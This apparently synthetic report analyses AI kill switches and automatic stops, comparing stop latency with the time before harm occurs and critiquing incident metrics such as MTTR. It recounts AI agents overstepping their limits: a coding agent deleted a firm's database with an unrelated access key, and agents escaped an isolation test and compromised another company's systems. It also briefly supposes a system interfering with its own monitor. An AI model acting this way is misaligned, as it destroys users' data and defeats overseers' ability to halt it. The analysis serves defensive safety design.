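# Automatic Stops for AI Systems: Detection Delay Against the Speed of Failure

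## What an automatic stop is and when its timing matters

An automatic stop is a mechanism that halts a process when a measured quantity passes a set limit, without waiting for a person to notice. Electricians install them in building wiring, stock exchanges use them when prices collapse, and programmers write them into software that depends on other software. Companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to add similar stops because some AI systems can now spend money, delete files and send messages without anyone checking each step.

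An automatic stop can work as designed and still prevent nothing if the harm is done before it acts. In spring 2026 an AI coding tool deleted the main database and latest backups of PocketOS, an American firm whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relayed founder Jeremy Crane's account that the deletion took nine seconds. The tool, Cursor, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model on a routine task when it met a mismatch in login credentials. It then deleted a storage volume using an access key unrelated to the task. The newest backup the firm could recover was three months old, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported that large gaps remained after a partial restoration. Neither account mentions an automatic stop. If one had needed ten seconds to notice missing records, it would have correctly raised an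 alarm and cut off the tool at once, but only after the data was gone.

### The parts of a stop

An automatic stop needs a sensor that measures something about the process, a trigger that applies a rule to the measurement to decide whether to stop, and an actuator that carries out the stop.

An ordinary electrical breaker opens when too much current flows, in order to protect wires and equipment, according to the training firm OSHAcademy. A ground-fault breaker protects people. Its sensor compares the current going out to a tool with the current coming back, and its trigger is a difference of about 5 milliamperes, a sign that current is leaking, possibly through a person. The actuator then cuts the power in as little as 1/40 of a second, according to the *Construction eTool* from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Someone who touches the faulty tool may still get a shock, but one too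 short to do harm. The 5-milliampere trigger leaves only a small margin, since *Protect You From Electrical Shock Hazards*, a leaflet from the US Congress's workplace office (OCWR), puts the current that can fatally disturb the heart as low as 10 milliamperes. The breaker doesn't protect a person who touches two live wires, according to an archived page of the U.S. Department of Labor, because the outgoing and returning currents then stay equal.

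The American trading halt uses the S&P 500 share index as its sensor, and exchanges compare the index with the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, in the US securities regulator's glossary for investors, lists three triggers. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. suspends trading across the market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Regulators introduced the halts after the crash of October 1987. Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* recounts that on 9 March 2020 the index dropped 7% within minutes of the opening and triggered the first halt since 1997. The first 7% had already been lost by then, since a halt can only protect against the part of a fall beyond its threshold.

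*Circuit Breaker* (2014), by the software engineer Martin Fowler, explains the version that programmers use and credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularizing it. When one program calls another across a network, the second may hang, and many waiting callers can then exhaust shared resources and bring down other systems. The breaker wraps the call and counts failures. It trips at a preset count, five in Fowler's example, and then returns an error for each new call instead of making it. After a pause it allows one trial call, and it resets if that call succeeds. In the example a call fails if it gets no answer within a hundredth of a second, so five timeouts in a row would trip the breaker in about a twentieth of a second. But one success sets the count back to zero, so a program that repeatedly fails four times and then succeeds once will never trip it. This is a reason to prefer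 a limit on the failure rate, a more sophisticated rule that Fowler also describes.

In this report, a circuit breaker is a stop that trips automatically when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, and all three devices fit that definition. A kill switch halts a system on command from a person or a program, and someone or something else has to detect the problem and decide to stop. The same device can be both, and Fowler advises that operations staff should be able to trip a software breaker by hand. Industry usage is looser. The trade publication TechTarget treats "kill switch" as the general term and lists circuit breakers as one type. It distinguishes them from "hard stops", which end the whole AI agent, while a breaker may halt only the part that is malfunctioning.

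Serious harm can occur before anyone gives the command to stop, as in a case described in Perez (2026), *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. Nothing in the account suggests that the button was faulty. For AI systems, it is not even settled who should press the button. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should have that power when a company buys software with an AI system inside.

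### AI deployments and tight coupling

Many AI services run one model for very many users. A fault in the model, or in the standing instructions its operator gives it, can therefore appear in every conversation at the same time, and the available stop may be crude. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez writes that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

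An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a payment service, so that it can carry out tasks as well as describe them. The model itself only produces output. If it writes a request to send an email, an ordinary program with access to the email account sends the email. Perez points out that an operator can halt the agent at that program, by revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection, regardless of what the model writes next. Agents can also work in groups, and halting one may leave the others running. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test meant to keep them isolated from one another, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

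TechTarget says that a stop for an agent must take effect in fractions of a second, since a delay of even a few seconds can let the agent do untold damage. The PocketOS deletion fits that advice, but an incident from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report, described in Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, does not. A financial firm had set an agent to reconcile its accounts. The agent met a corrupted record, went into a loop and made over 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. No attacker was involved. If the spending ran evenly over a full hour, a stop five minutes in would have held the bill to around $4,000, and a person with a phone could have acted that quickly if alerted.

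The usual terms for this difference come from the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he developed what became known as normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means "no slack or buffer or give between two items", in Perrow's words, quoted in the essay *When Accidents Are Normal*. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of his book, says that a tightly coupled process, once begun, has to be completed within a certain period.

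Slack in a system gives a stop time to work. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe how events that operators could easily contain in a loosely coupled system escalate in a tightly coupled one before anyone understands the situation well enough to correct it. They give air traffic control as an example of a system that was deliberately loosened. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors with few links between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone, even if they react more slowly.

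Perrow argued that added safety devices can themselves cause accidents because they add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept this point about redundant devices but reject the conclusion that accidents are inevitable, since designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling between components. They also rank protection systems among the least effective and most costly routes to safety. That ranking relies on an earlier book by Leveson, one of the colleagues, so a reader may want further evidence. Still, an automatic stop is a protection system, so theirs is a fair objection to any plan that relies on a stop alone.

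It is not fully settled whether AI agents are a tightly coupled technology. Perez classes all agentic AI that way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI might cause a catastrophe, takes the more careful view that applying Perrow to a particular deployment requires an account of the interactions in it. That view seems right, because the coupling lies mostly in what surrounds the model. Two of the tight links at PocketOS were that the key allowed a deletion with no confirmation step and that the latest backups sat in the same volume as the data. Even with the same model, a confirmation step would have given somebody a chance to refuse the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have let the firm restore its records.

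### The timeline of an incident

An invented case helps distinguish the moments that matter. An online shop lets an AI agent answer customers and pay refunds to their cards. Its policy allows refunds only within 30 days of purchase. One morning an employee edits the policy file the agent uses and accidentally deletes the time limit. From the first wrong refund onwards, the agent pays two refunds a minute that it should have refused, averaging $50 each. An IBM executive has described a similar case in which a customer service agent approved refunds against its company's policy, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today.

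| Time | Point on the timeline | What happens at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Onset | The edited file goes live. No refund is wrong yet. |
| 09:04 | First visible sign | The first wrong refund appears in the payment log. Nobody is looking at the log. |
| 09:30 | Alarm | A monitor that adds up refunds every half hour finds the total above its limit and alerts the duty manager. |
| 09:42 | Decision | The manager has read a sample of the refunds and concludes that the agent must stop. |
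| 09:45 | Order | The manager reaches the one colleague with access to the kill switch, who presses it. |
| 09:51 | Effective stop | The last running copy of the agent loses access to the payment service. |
| 09:55 | Last harm | The payment service pays the last wrong refund that was still in its queue. |

By then the shop has paid 94 wrong refunds, worth $4,700. Detection latency, the time from onset to alarm, is 30 minutes. Decision latency, from the alarm to the order, is 15 minutes, and actuation latency, from the order until the agent has stopped acting everywhere, is 6. The total stop time is 51 minutes. If the shop replaced the manager and the colleague with a circuit breaker that gave the order at the moment of the alarm, the agent would stop at 09:36, after 64 wrong refunds worth $3,200. Automating the decision would save just under a third of the money. Most of the loss builds up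 between the first visible sign and the alarm, when the evidence is already in a log.

That gap can be very wide because many AI failures are hard to notice. Digital Today also reports that a drinks manufacturer's AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production until there were hundreds of thousands of surplus units. If a stop monitors the wrong signal, the gap can stay open indefinitely. A breaker like the one Fowler describes, which counts failed calls, would never trip on the shop's wrong refunds, because each one is a payment that went through.

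The events in the last two rows of the table can also happen in the opposite order. At the shop, harm continues for four minutes after the agent stops, because payments were already on their way. In the PocketOS case, the deletion was over in nine seconds, and any stop would have come after the last harm. Containment is the point after which a failure causes no new harm. Recovery is the separate work of repairing the damage, which may take months.

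Whether 51 minutes is fast enough depends on how quickly the money leaves the shop. If the shop sent refunds to the bank in one batch each night, no money would have left by 09:51, and staff could still cancel all 94 payments. If the faulty file had instead led the agent to refund every past customer in a single command at 09:04, the same stop would have saved no money. The fault in the file and the stop time are the same in all these versions, but the available time differs. Available time is the period from onset until the harm to be prevented has occurred, and a stop prevents that harm only if its stop time is shorter than the available time.

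The timeline records only what the system did and when, so this analysis does not require a view on whether the agent has goals or a mind. A careless edit and a deliberate scheme would cost the shop the same if they produced the same refunds at the same times. If a system interfered with its own monitor or switch, the timeline would show a later alarm or a later effective stop.

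## The timing condition, stated exactly

### The argument in premises

The argument for an automatic stop has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Harm grows after onset, so at least some of it comes later than the fault.
2. The trigger detects the fault.
3. Once the stop takes effect, the harm stops growing.
4. The stop time is shorter than the available time.
5. Therefore the stop contains the failure before the harm to be prevented occurs.

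Because the conclusion follows from the premises, it can be wrong in a particular case only if a premise fails there. A breaker that counts failed calls never detects refunds that go through, so it never stops them, however much time is available. At the online shop, payments already in the queue went out for four minutes after the agent had stopped. When harm continues after the stop, the available time has to cover that extra time too.

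The available time can be calculated only after someone specifies the harm to be prevented. Suppose the shop counts each wrong refund from the moment the agent orders it. The available time is then 4 minutes if the shop wants to pay no wrong refunds, about 14 minutes if it wants to keep the loss under $1,000, and about 54 minutes if the limit is $5,000. The shop's stop time of 51 minutes is short enough only for the $5,000 limit.

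### The strict form and its precedents in engineering

Written out in full, the timing premise is an inequality:

detection latency + decision latency + actuation latency < available time

In this strict form, a stop either meets the condition or fails it. Engineers have used the same inequality for decades under other names.

In chemical plants and refineries, the available time is called the process safety time, a term used in IEC 61511, the international standard for their automatic shutdown systems. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives the definition as the period between a failure in the process or its ordinary control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. According to a note to the definition, this time is a property of the process only, so changing the shutdown system doesn't lengthen or shorten it.

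Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee that writes the standard and heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, argues that engineers often misuse the term "process safety time". He describes a reactor whose cooling pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, and then heat builds up until the temperature leaves its normal range. Later the temperature reaches the trip point, the value at which the shutdown system acts, but the sensor lags because its metal sleeve has to warm up too. All these minutes count towards the process safety time, but the shutdown system can't act during any of them. The committee therefore plans to base the requirement on a "maximum equipment response time", which runs from when the sensor reaches the trip point until the vessel bursts. The set of standards the IEC (2026) published in February still contained the 2016 text with its 2017 amendment.

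Either starting point gives the right answer if the engineer uses it on both sides of the inequality. Suppose a reactor would burst 20 minutes after the pump fails, the temperature reaches the trip point after 15 minutes, and the shutdown takes 8. The shutdown would finish at 23 minutes, 3 minutes too late. An engineer who compared the 8 minutes, counted from the trip point, with the 20, counted from the pump failure, would wrongly conclude that the shutdown was fast enough. An AI operator makes the same mistake by comparing the time from alert to shutdown with the time from the start of a failure to the damage.

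In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for safety engineers, Dearden (2022) states the condition with an allowance for wear. The response times of the sensor, the logic unit and the final element (usually a valve), all taken at the end of their service life, must add up to less than the process safety time minus any delay in tripping. He counts from the trip point because it may be impossible to tell when the original failure occurred. A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the process safety time. Dearden finds this somewhat arbitrary because, over ten years, it amounts to assuming that the equipment slows by 7% a year, compounded. That allowance is sensible for a valve that may clog but large for an electrical switch. Marszal also rejects the rule and prefers to divide the total among the components. He usually allows 10 seconds: one for the sensor,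 one for the logic unit and eight for the valve, because valves are slow.

Engineers can also leave more time for the shutdown by lowering the trip point, though this causes more false stops. IEC (2003), the guidance to an earlier edition of the standard, places the trip point outside the normal operating range but below the hazardous value, with an allowance for the system's response time.

Carmakers use the fault tolerant time interval from ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, quote its definition as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. Because the interval is a minimum, the engineer has to design for dense traffic, where a steering fault may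 cause a collision within a second, even though the same fault may do nothing for a minute on an empty road.

Jones and colleagues note that engineers can record precisely when a fault occurs but must judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. They propose scoring the danger around the car continuously from 0 to 100, using distance, relative speed, visibility and similar factors, and ending the interval when the score passes a set threshold. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, but others can inspect that choice and repeat the measurement. AI operators have the same problem with harms such as bad advice, where people could reasonably disagree by days about when the harm began.

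In power grids, the critical clearing time is the longest a fault such as a short circuit can last before the system loses stability. A generator's rotor normally turns in step with the rest of the grid. During a nearby short circuit, the generator can't send out all its power, but the turbine keeps driving it, so the rotor speeds up and pulls ahead. Unless breakers disconnect the faulty line early enough for the rotor to slow and swing back, the rotor falls out of step permanently.

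The boundary between the two outcomes is very sharp. NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, an Indian engineering course text, simulates a generator that briefly loses its connection to the grid. The rotor's lead grows smoothly during the interruption. The generator stays stable if the connection returns after 0.253 seconds, but loses step if it returns after 0.2531 seconds, a tenth of a millisecond later.

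According to *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, an EU guideline requires each operator to keep its clearing times below the critical value wherever a fault could destabilise a wide area. Some operators add no safety margin beyond the calculation itself, while another approach adds a fixed 50 milliseconds. The operators estimate that their calculations are accurate to within 5 to 10 milliseconds. The critical time also changes with the state of the grid. A generator at high output or low voltage is closer to its limit when a fault begins, so many operators calculate for those conditions.

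An AI agent's available time likewise depends on its situation at onset, above all on what it can access. Grid operators can calculate their limit from known physics, and carmakers can measure theirs by injecting faults into test vehicles, but an operator of an AI agent can work out the available time only for actions that somebody has thought of in advance. Nobody at PocketOS would have had a reason to work it out for an agent deleting the main database during a routine task.

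### The graded form and four harm curves

Most failures are less abrupt than a generator losing step, and a stop that comes too late to prevent the first harm can still prevent the next. The graded form of the condition measures how much:

harm prevented = eventual harm − harm done by the stop time

Eventual harm is the total harm the failure would have caused without the stop. The formula assumes that harm ends when the stop takes effect. The value of a given stop then depends on the harm curve, which shows the total harm at each moment after onset. The table shows four invented failures. A unit of harm could be a dollar, a deleted record or an infected machine.

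| Harm curve | By 10 min | By 20 min | By 60 min | By 75 min | Eventual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, at 15 minutes | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Linear, 150 units a minute up to 10,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Exponential, starting at 1 and doubling every 5 minutes | 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 32,768 | No limit |
| Exponential, as above, up to a ceiling of 10,000 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

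When all the harm comes at once, the graded form gives the same answer as the strict form. Spending on a faster stop is wasted unless it brings the stop time below the available time. If the available time is between 10 and 20 minutes, cutting the stop time from 60 minutes to 20 prevents none of the harm, but cutting it to 10 prevents all of it. The PocketOS deletion was close to this type.

When harm is linear, each minute saved prevents the same amount of harm. The shop lost $100 for each minute its agent ran, so its owner can compare the price of a faster monitor with the refunds it would save. A stop at any point before the end prevents some of the harm.

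If harm grows exponentially, starting at H and doubling every d minutes, it reaches H × 2^(t/d) after t minutes. With a doubling time of 5 minutes, harm reaches 16H if the stop takes 20 minutes and 4H if it takes 10. At this rate, stopping 10 minutes sooner always divides the harm by four, but the absolute reduction is larger when the original stop time is longer. Cutting the stop time from 20 minutes to 10 prevents 12H of harm, and cutting it from 70 to 60 prevents 12,288H.

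The formula depends only on the ratio of stop time to doubling time, so halving the stop time has the same effect as making the harm take twice as long to double. For this reason, a later section considers ways to slow the failure instead. Pure exponential growth never ends, so it has no final amount of harm. Calculating how much harm a stop prevented requires assuming a time at which something else would have ended the growth.

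In practice growth has a limit, because a failure runs out of records to delete or machines to infect. In the table's last row, one initial case grows to the ceiling of 10,000 in about 66 minutes. Three quarters of the total harm occurs in the last 10 minutes and half in the last 5, so a stop at 61 minutes prevents about half of it and a stop at 67 minutes prevents none. A stop at 20 minutes prevents 99.8%, and a stop at 10 minutes would prevent barely more. Measured against the total, this failure behaves much like one that does all its harm at once about an hour after onset. If growth slowed gradually as targets ran out, the benefit of stopping would fall off less abruptly, and the failure would reach only about half the ceiling at 66 minutes.

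A slow start can mislead an operator who sets the trigger by the amount of harm done. Suppose the trigger trips at 1,000 units. The linear failure reaches that level in under 7 minutes and takes another hour to reach 10,000. The exponential failure takes 50 minutes to reach 1,000 and less than 17 more to reach 10,000. Most of the available time has passed before it reaches the trip point, as with the temperature in Marszal's reactor. A lower trip point would leave more time to respond, within limits on detection that a later section discusses.

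### Why average times mislead

A stop has to be faster than the failure in each incident, not only on average. Suppose an operator's stop takes 5 minutes on average, and failures leave an average of 10 minutes to act. Both times vary from one incident to the next, so the stop can still be too slow in some incidents.

The loss is easy to calculate if the two times are independent and each follows an exponential distribution. That is the usual model for a wait that is equally likely to end in any coming minute, however long it has already lasted. While neither event has happened, the stop arrives at a rate of 1/5 per minute and the harm at 1/10. The stop is therefore twice as likely as the harm to come first:

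chance that the stop wins = (1/5) ÷ (1/5 + 1/10) = 2/3

If a stop takes 5 minutes on average and failures allow 10 minutes on average, the stop comes too late in one case in three. The share of late stops is the average stop time divided by the sum of the two averages, here 5/15. To be late in only one case in a hundred against the same failures, the operator would need an average stop time of about 6 seconds.

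Making the stop time more consistent would not solve the problem. If the stop always took exactly 5 minutes and the available time still varied as before, the stop would come too late in 39% of failures. The irregular stop does better because it is sometimes quick enough to beat a very fast failure. If instead every failure allowed exactly 10 minutes and only the stop time varied, the stop would come too late in about 14% of failures. In this example, an operator who has timed only the stop has not measured the variation between failures, which matters more than the variation between stops.

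These numbers depend on the assumed exponential distribution, which includes many very short times. Nearly one failure in ten allows less than a minute. If failure times varied less around the same average, the stop would be too late less often. The numbers also depend on stop times being independent of failure times. Some triggers respond sooner when harm grows faster. If a stop always took half the available time, the averages could still be 5 and 10 minutes, but the stop would always be in time. If the slowest stops always coincided with the fastest failures, the stop would be too late for 38% of failures.

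The average stop time can also be a misleading guide to the amount of harm. If a stop takes 10 minutes half the time and 30 minutes the other half, the failure that doubles every 5 minutes causes either 4 or 64 units of harm, an average of 34. A stop that always took 20 minutes would have the same average time but allow only 16 units. When harm grows exponentially, an operator can reduce it more by eliminating the slowest stops than by speeding up the typical one.

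Safety engineers avoid the problem by comparing the longest time a stop could take with the shortest time available for it. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, a chip manufacturer's explanation of these standards, advises engineers to add up the maximum guaranteed response times of the parts. The OPC Foundation's definition of *safety function response time* for industrial networks goes further and takes the worst case with errors or failures in the safety function itself.

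That comparison is only possible if both limits exist, and engineers often have to create them. Analog Devices gives the example of an uncaged robot that must stop before an approaching person can reach it. Designers generally assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot needs half a second to stop, a laser scanner has to detect anyone who comes within 0.8 metres, plus an allowance for the robot's own movement. A robot that takes longer to stop needs a wider zone. The designer chooses how much time will be available and lays out the workspace to provide it. An AI operator who relies on a manager answering the phone has no guaranteed maximum stopping time. If an agent can delete data with one command, the minimum time available to stop it is close to zero.

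### What the condition leaves out

A stop must meet the strict condition to prevent a particular harm, but one that doesn't can still limit the total harm. The shop's 51-minute stop is too slow to keep losses under $1,000, but without it the agent would have gone on losing $6,000 an hour. People can also fully repair some harms afterwards, as PocketOS could have done with separate backups.

A stop that meets the condition can still fail, because it may miss part of the system. Suppose it halts 90% of the running copies of a faulty program. If each copy does harm at a steady rate, the total rate of harm falls to a tenth of what it was and stays there. If the number of copies doubles every 5 minutes, the remaining tenth grows back to the original number in less than 17 minutes. The stop then only delays the harm, unless it also slows the spread below the contagion threshold, so that each copy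 produces fewer than one new copy on average.

A specification for a stop therefore needs to state how much must stop as well as how soon. IEC's older guidance gives the example of a steam heating system, where it may be enough to cut the flow below 10% of normal within one minute. Other processes need a tight shut-off within a few seconds. Similarly, an operator might only need to remove an AI agent's ability to make payments, and could let it keep answering questions. If a failure copies itself, leaving 10% of it running would be a mistake, because the remainder could keep copying.

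The inequality also omits any harm that stopping causes. Analog Devices notes that the safe state of a spinning motor is typically a standstill, unless the motor is on an aeroplane in flight.

### Recent versions of the argument for AI

*The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, applies the timing condition most directly to AI products. It proposes comparing a feature's "blast time", roughly the time it needs to do serious damage, with its containment time, the time from the decision to stop the feature until it has stopped. On this view, a feature has no kill switch if its containment time is longer than its blast time. The post opens with an agent that filed 1,200 wrong tickets in the 43 minutes before its switch took effect, but it names no company and gives no source, so the case can only illustrate the idea.

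The proposal is useful because it sets a separate limit for each feature. An agent that writes to outside systems and can't undo its actions may have a blast time of milliseconds, while a purely advisory feature may have hours. The post describes three kinds of switch: a circuit breaker inside the running program, which acts within milliseconds to a few seconds; a central setting, which reaches every machine in seconds to a minute; and a new software release, which takes minutes to tens of minutes. For each feature, the team should install the cheapest switch that is faster than the blast time, so an agent that runs one batch of work each night doesn't need the fastest kind. Marszal's exception for very large valves follows the same logic, allowing 30 seconds if the process can wait that long.

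A slower switch can still limit the damage, so the post goes too far in claiming that it is no switch at all. The post imagines an agent that does five seconds' worth of irreversible damage with each request, and a switch that takes three minutes. The agent does 36 requests' worth of damage before it stops, and the post dismisses the switch as theatre. But the damage grows linearly and would have continued without the switch. Multiplying the rate of damage by the delay, as the post also does, is a better way to judge such cases. At $1 a second, a 60-second switch means a loss of at least $60 per incident. Many companies would accept that, and the others can work out what a faster switch is worth.

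Containment time also starts only at the decision to stop, so at the online shop it would cover only 6 of the 51 minutes. The post recommends automatic triggers for the fastest switch, such as limits on errors or spending, but its formula leaves out the time they need to detect a fault. An operator who matched containment time to blast time as described could still stop the system too late in most cases, because detection took too long.

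The post differs from traditional safety engineering on how to find the numbers. It recommends timing the switch every quarter, from the key press to the last request served, and relying on measurements rather than estimates. A standard for industrial networks that Analog Devices quotes allows measurements only as a "plausibility check" on a calculated worst case. A drill can expose a delay that nobody knew about, for example after another team has added a cache between the switch and the agent. But a drill in a quiet hour cannot show how long the switch takes when the network is overloaded, and a fast failure may itself cause the overload. Drills and worst-case calculations are both worth doing, but the calculated worst case should set the limit when the harm cannot be undone.

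*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies a related argument to society as a whole. It compares the capabilities of AI systems with the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them, and calls the difference the capability–control gap. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The paper cautions that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet subtract one from the other, and that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may still have a margin. The timing condition avoids the problem with units because both of its sides are in minutes, but it requires an onset, a moment from which to start counting. The paper also considers a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take them back, and a process like that may have no onset.

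## What incident-response measures say about the condition

Companies that run online services routinely time their incidents, and an operator who wants to know whether a stop is fast enough will probably check those records first. The records mostly contain quarterly or yearly averages, each called the "mean time to" reach some point in an incident. None of these averages measures the stop time or accounts for the available time.

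### What the averages measure

The table applies four common measures to the online shop's morning. Suppose the duty manager pressed a button at 09:31 to confirm seeing the alert, and staff restarted the agent with a corrected policy file at 10:30.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to detect | Onset | First alarm | 30 minutes |
| Mean time to acknowledge | First alarm | Somebody confirms seeing it | 1 minute |
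| Mean time to contain | Onset | Last new harm | 55 minutes |
| Mean time to recover | Onset | Normal service returns | 90 minutes |

Time to detect is the same as detection latency. Time to acknowledge covers only the start of decision latency, which at the shop was 15 minutes. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, warns that engineers with a target for this measure can acknowledge alerts quickly without dealing with them. Time to contain is closest to the stop time, but at the shop it includes the four minutes when queued payments were still going out.

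The abbreviation MTTR is especially ambiguous because the R can stand for recover, repair, restore, respond or resolve. Resolve AI's *What is MTTR?* explains that recovery typically ends when the system is back online and passes its health checks, while resolving an incident also includes cleaning up and preventing a repeat. If the shop spent three weeks asking customers to return the money, its MTTR for the incident could be 90 minutes or three weeks, depending on the definition.

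The owner couldn't learn from either figure when the harm stopped. At PocketOS the harm was over in seconds, but recovery remained incomplete. The measured recovery time can also end before the harm does. If the shop's payment queue had held a day's worth of wrong refunds, the restarted agent would have passed its health checks at 10:30, but the payment service would have kept paying the refunds until the next morning.

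### When the clock starts and which incidents count

Many teams start timing at the first alarm, because that is when their software opens a record. At the shop, this would reduce the measured time to detect to zero and the measured stop time from 51 minutes to 21. If the owner wanted to keep the loss under $3,000, the shop had about 34 minutes from onset. A stop time of 21 minutes would seem to meet that limit, but the loss passed $3,000 while the manager was still reading the sample of refunds. Comparing the two figures repeats the reactor engineer's mistake, because the limit is counted from onset and the stop time from the alarm.

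Even careful records can have doubtful start and end times, according to Courtney Nash in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*. Nash runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports on software failures. She points out that somebody has to decide when an incident began and ended, that some companies automate this and others don't, and that a recorded duration can be negative. If the start time was recorded too late, an operator can often correct it by checking the logs for when the failure began. The shop's file system, for example, would show when the edited policy went live.

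That correction is impossible for a fault that nobody has found. Suppose an operator's monitors catch eight faults in a year, each after five minutes, while a ninth runs unseen. The mean time to detect is five minutes. If a better monitor then finds the ninth fault 90 days after it began, the mean rises to ten days. Anyone who watches only the average will think detection has become much worse, even though it has improved.

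Minor incidents are often missing too. The 2021 VOID report found few accounts of near misses, which are incidents that staff had to deal with but customers didn't notice. According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, the report suggests that near misses are harder to detect, that companies don't start a formal process for them, and that publishing them could harm a company's image. Near misses matter for the timing condition because some of them are stops that came in time.

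### Why a mean says little about the next incident

Recorded incidents vary widely in length. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) reports that durations in VOID, which by then held almost 10,000 incidents from 613 organisations, cluster at the short end and have a long tail. In the 2021 edition, 53% of incidents were over within two hours, as far as outsiders could see. A single long incident can dominate an average. ClickHouse, a database company, gives the example of three incidents lasting 45, 20 and 250 minutes, whose mean of 105 minutes is far from all three.

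*Measuring Incident Duration*, a statistical analysis, models incident durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. With settings based on one company's incidents, half of the modelled incidents last less than 70 minutes and 5% last more than nine hours. Their mean duration is about 153 minutes, and nearly three quarters are shorter than that. If these were stop times and every failure had to be stopped within three hours, the mean would meet the condition with 27 minutes to spare, but more than a fifth of the stops would come too late.

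The Surfing Complexity blog post *MTTR* (2024) takes the more extreme view that durations follow a power law, a distribution in which very long incidents are even more common, and that trends in MTTR therefore carry "no useful information at all". It suggests testing for a power law by checking whether a few long incidents account for most of the lost time. That test is weak, because the longest 11% of incidents already account for half the total in the lognormal distribution above. The 2022 VOID report found that durations looked lognormal at some organisations but not at others. An operator planning for the slowest stops would want to know which distribution applies, but the mean is a poor guide in both.

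### Can a team tell whether its stops are getting faster?

In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Štěpán Davidovič used a simulation at Google to test whether a team can tell from average incident length if a new tool has helped. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) He used three sets of real incidents, with 798, 350 and 2,186 cases according to slides by Nash (2022). The simulation draws two random groups of incidents from one set, shortens every incident in one group by 10%, and compares the two means. Repeating this many times shows how often chance hides the improvement.

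MTTR often rose even in runs with a real improvement. FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes increases in 38% of those runs for Company A, 40% for Company B and 20% for Company C, which had the most incidents. MTTR also fell in some runs where Davidovič had changed nothing. Medians and 95th percentiles did not work well either. When Nash's team repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, MTTR rose in about a third of the runs.

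*Measuring Incident Duration* accepts this criticism of the mean but argues against abandoning durations altogether. Its own simulation compares geometric means, which very long incidents distort less, and counts an improvement only if it is statistically significant.

| Incidents in each group | Real cut in duration | Runs that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |
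| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |

An organisation with 100 incidents a year would need about 80 years to collect the data for the last row. At the online shop, replacing the manager with a circuit breaker would shorten the stop time by 29%. With 100 incidents before the change and 100 after, and durations this variable, the shop would have only about an even chance of detecting the benefit in its total stop times. If it recorded decision latency separately, it would see the effect at once, because that latency would fall from 15 minutes to almost nothing.

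Nash also found no correlation between the length of an incident and its severity across about 7,000 cases, apart from tiny effects at two companies. This is consistent with the premise that harm grows after onset, which means only that a later stop allows at least as much harm as an earlier one within the same incident. Different failures grow at very different speeds, so a ten-minute failure can easily do more harm than a three-week one. The severity ratings are also a rough measure of harm because they typically came from companies' own status pages.

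MTTR remains popular despite these results. In Google's podcast *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, both guests complained that MTTR had reappeared in a keynote, and the host said people still base decisions on it.

### Breakout time and dwell time

In a computer break-in, the available time depends largely on the intruder. Security firms use the term "breakout time" for the period between an intruder's first access and first move to another system. If the goal is to stop the intruder from spreading through a network, the breakout time is the available time.

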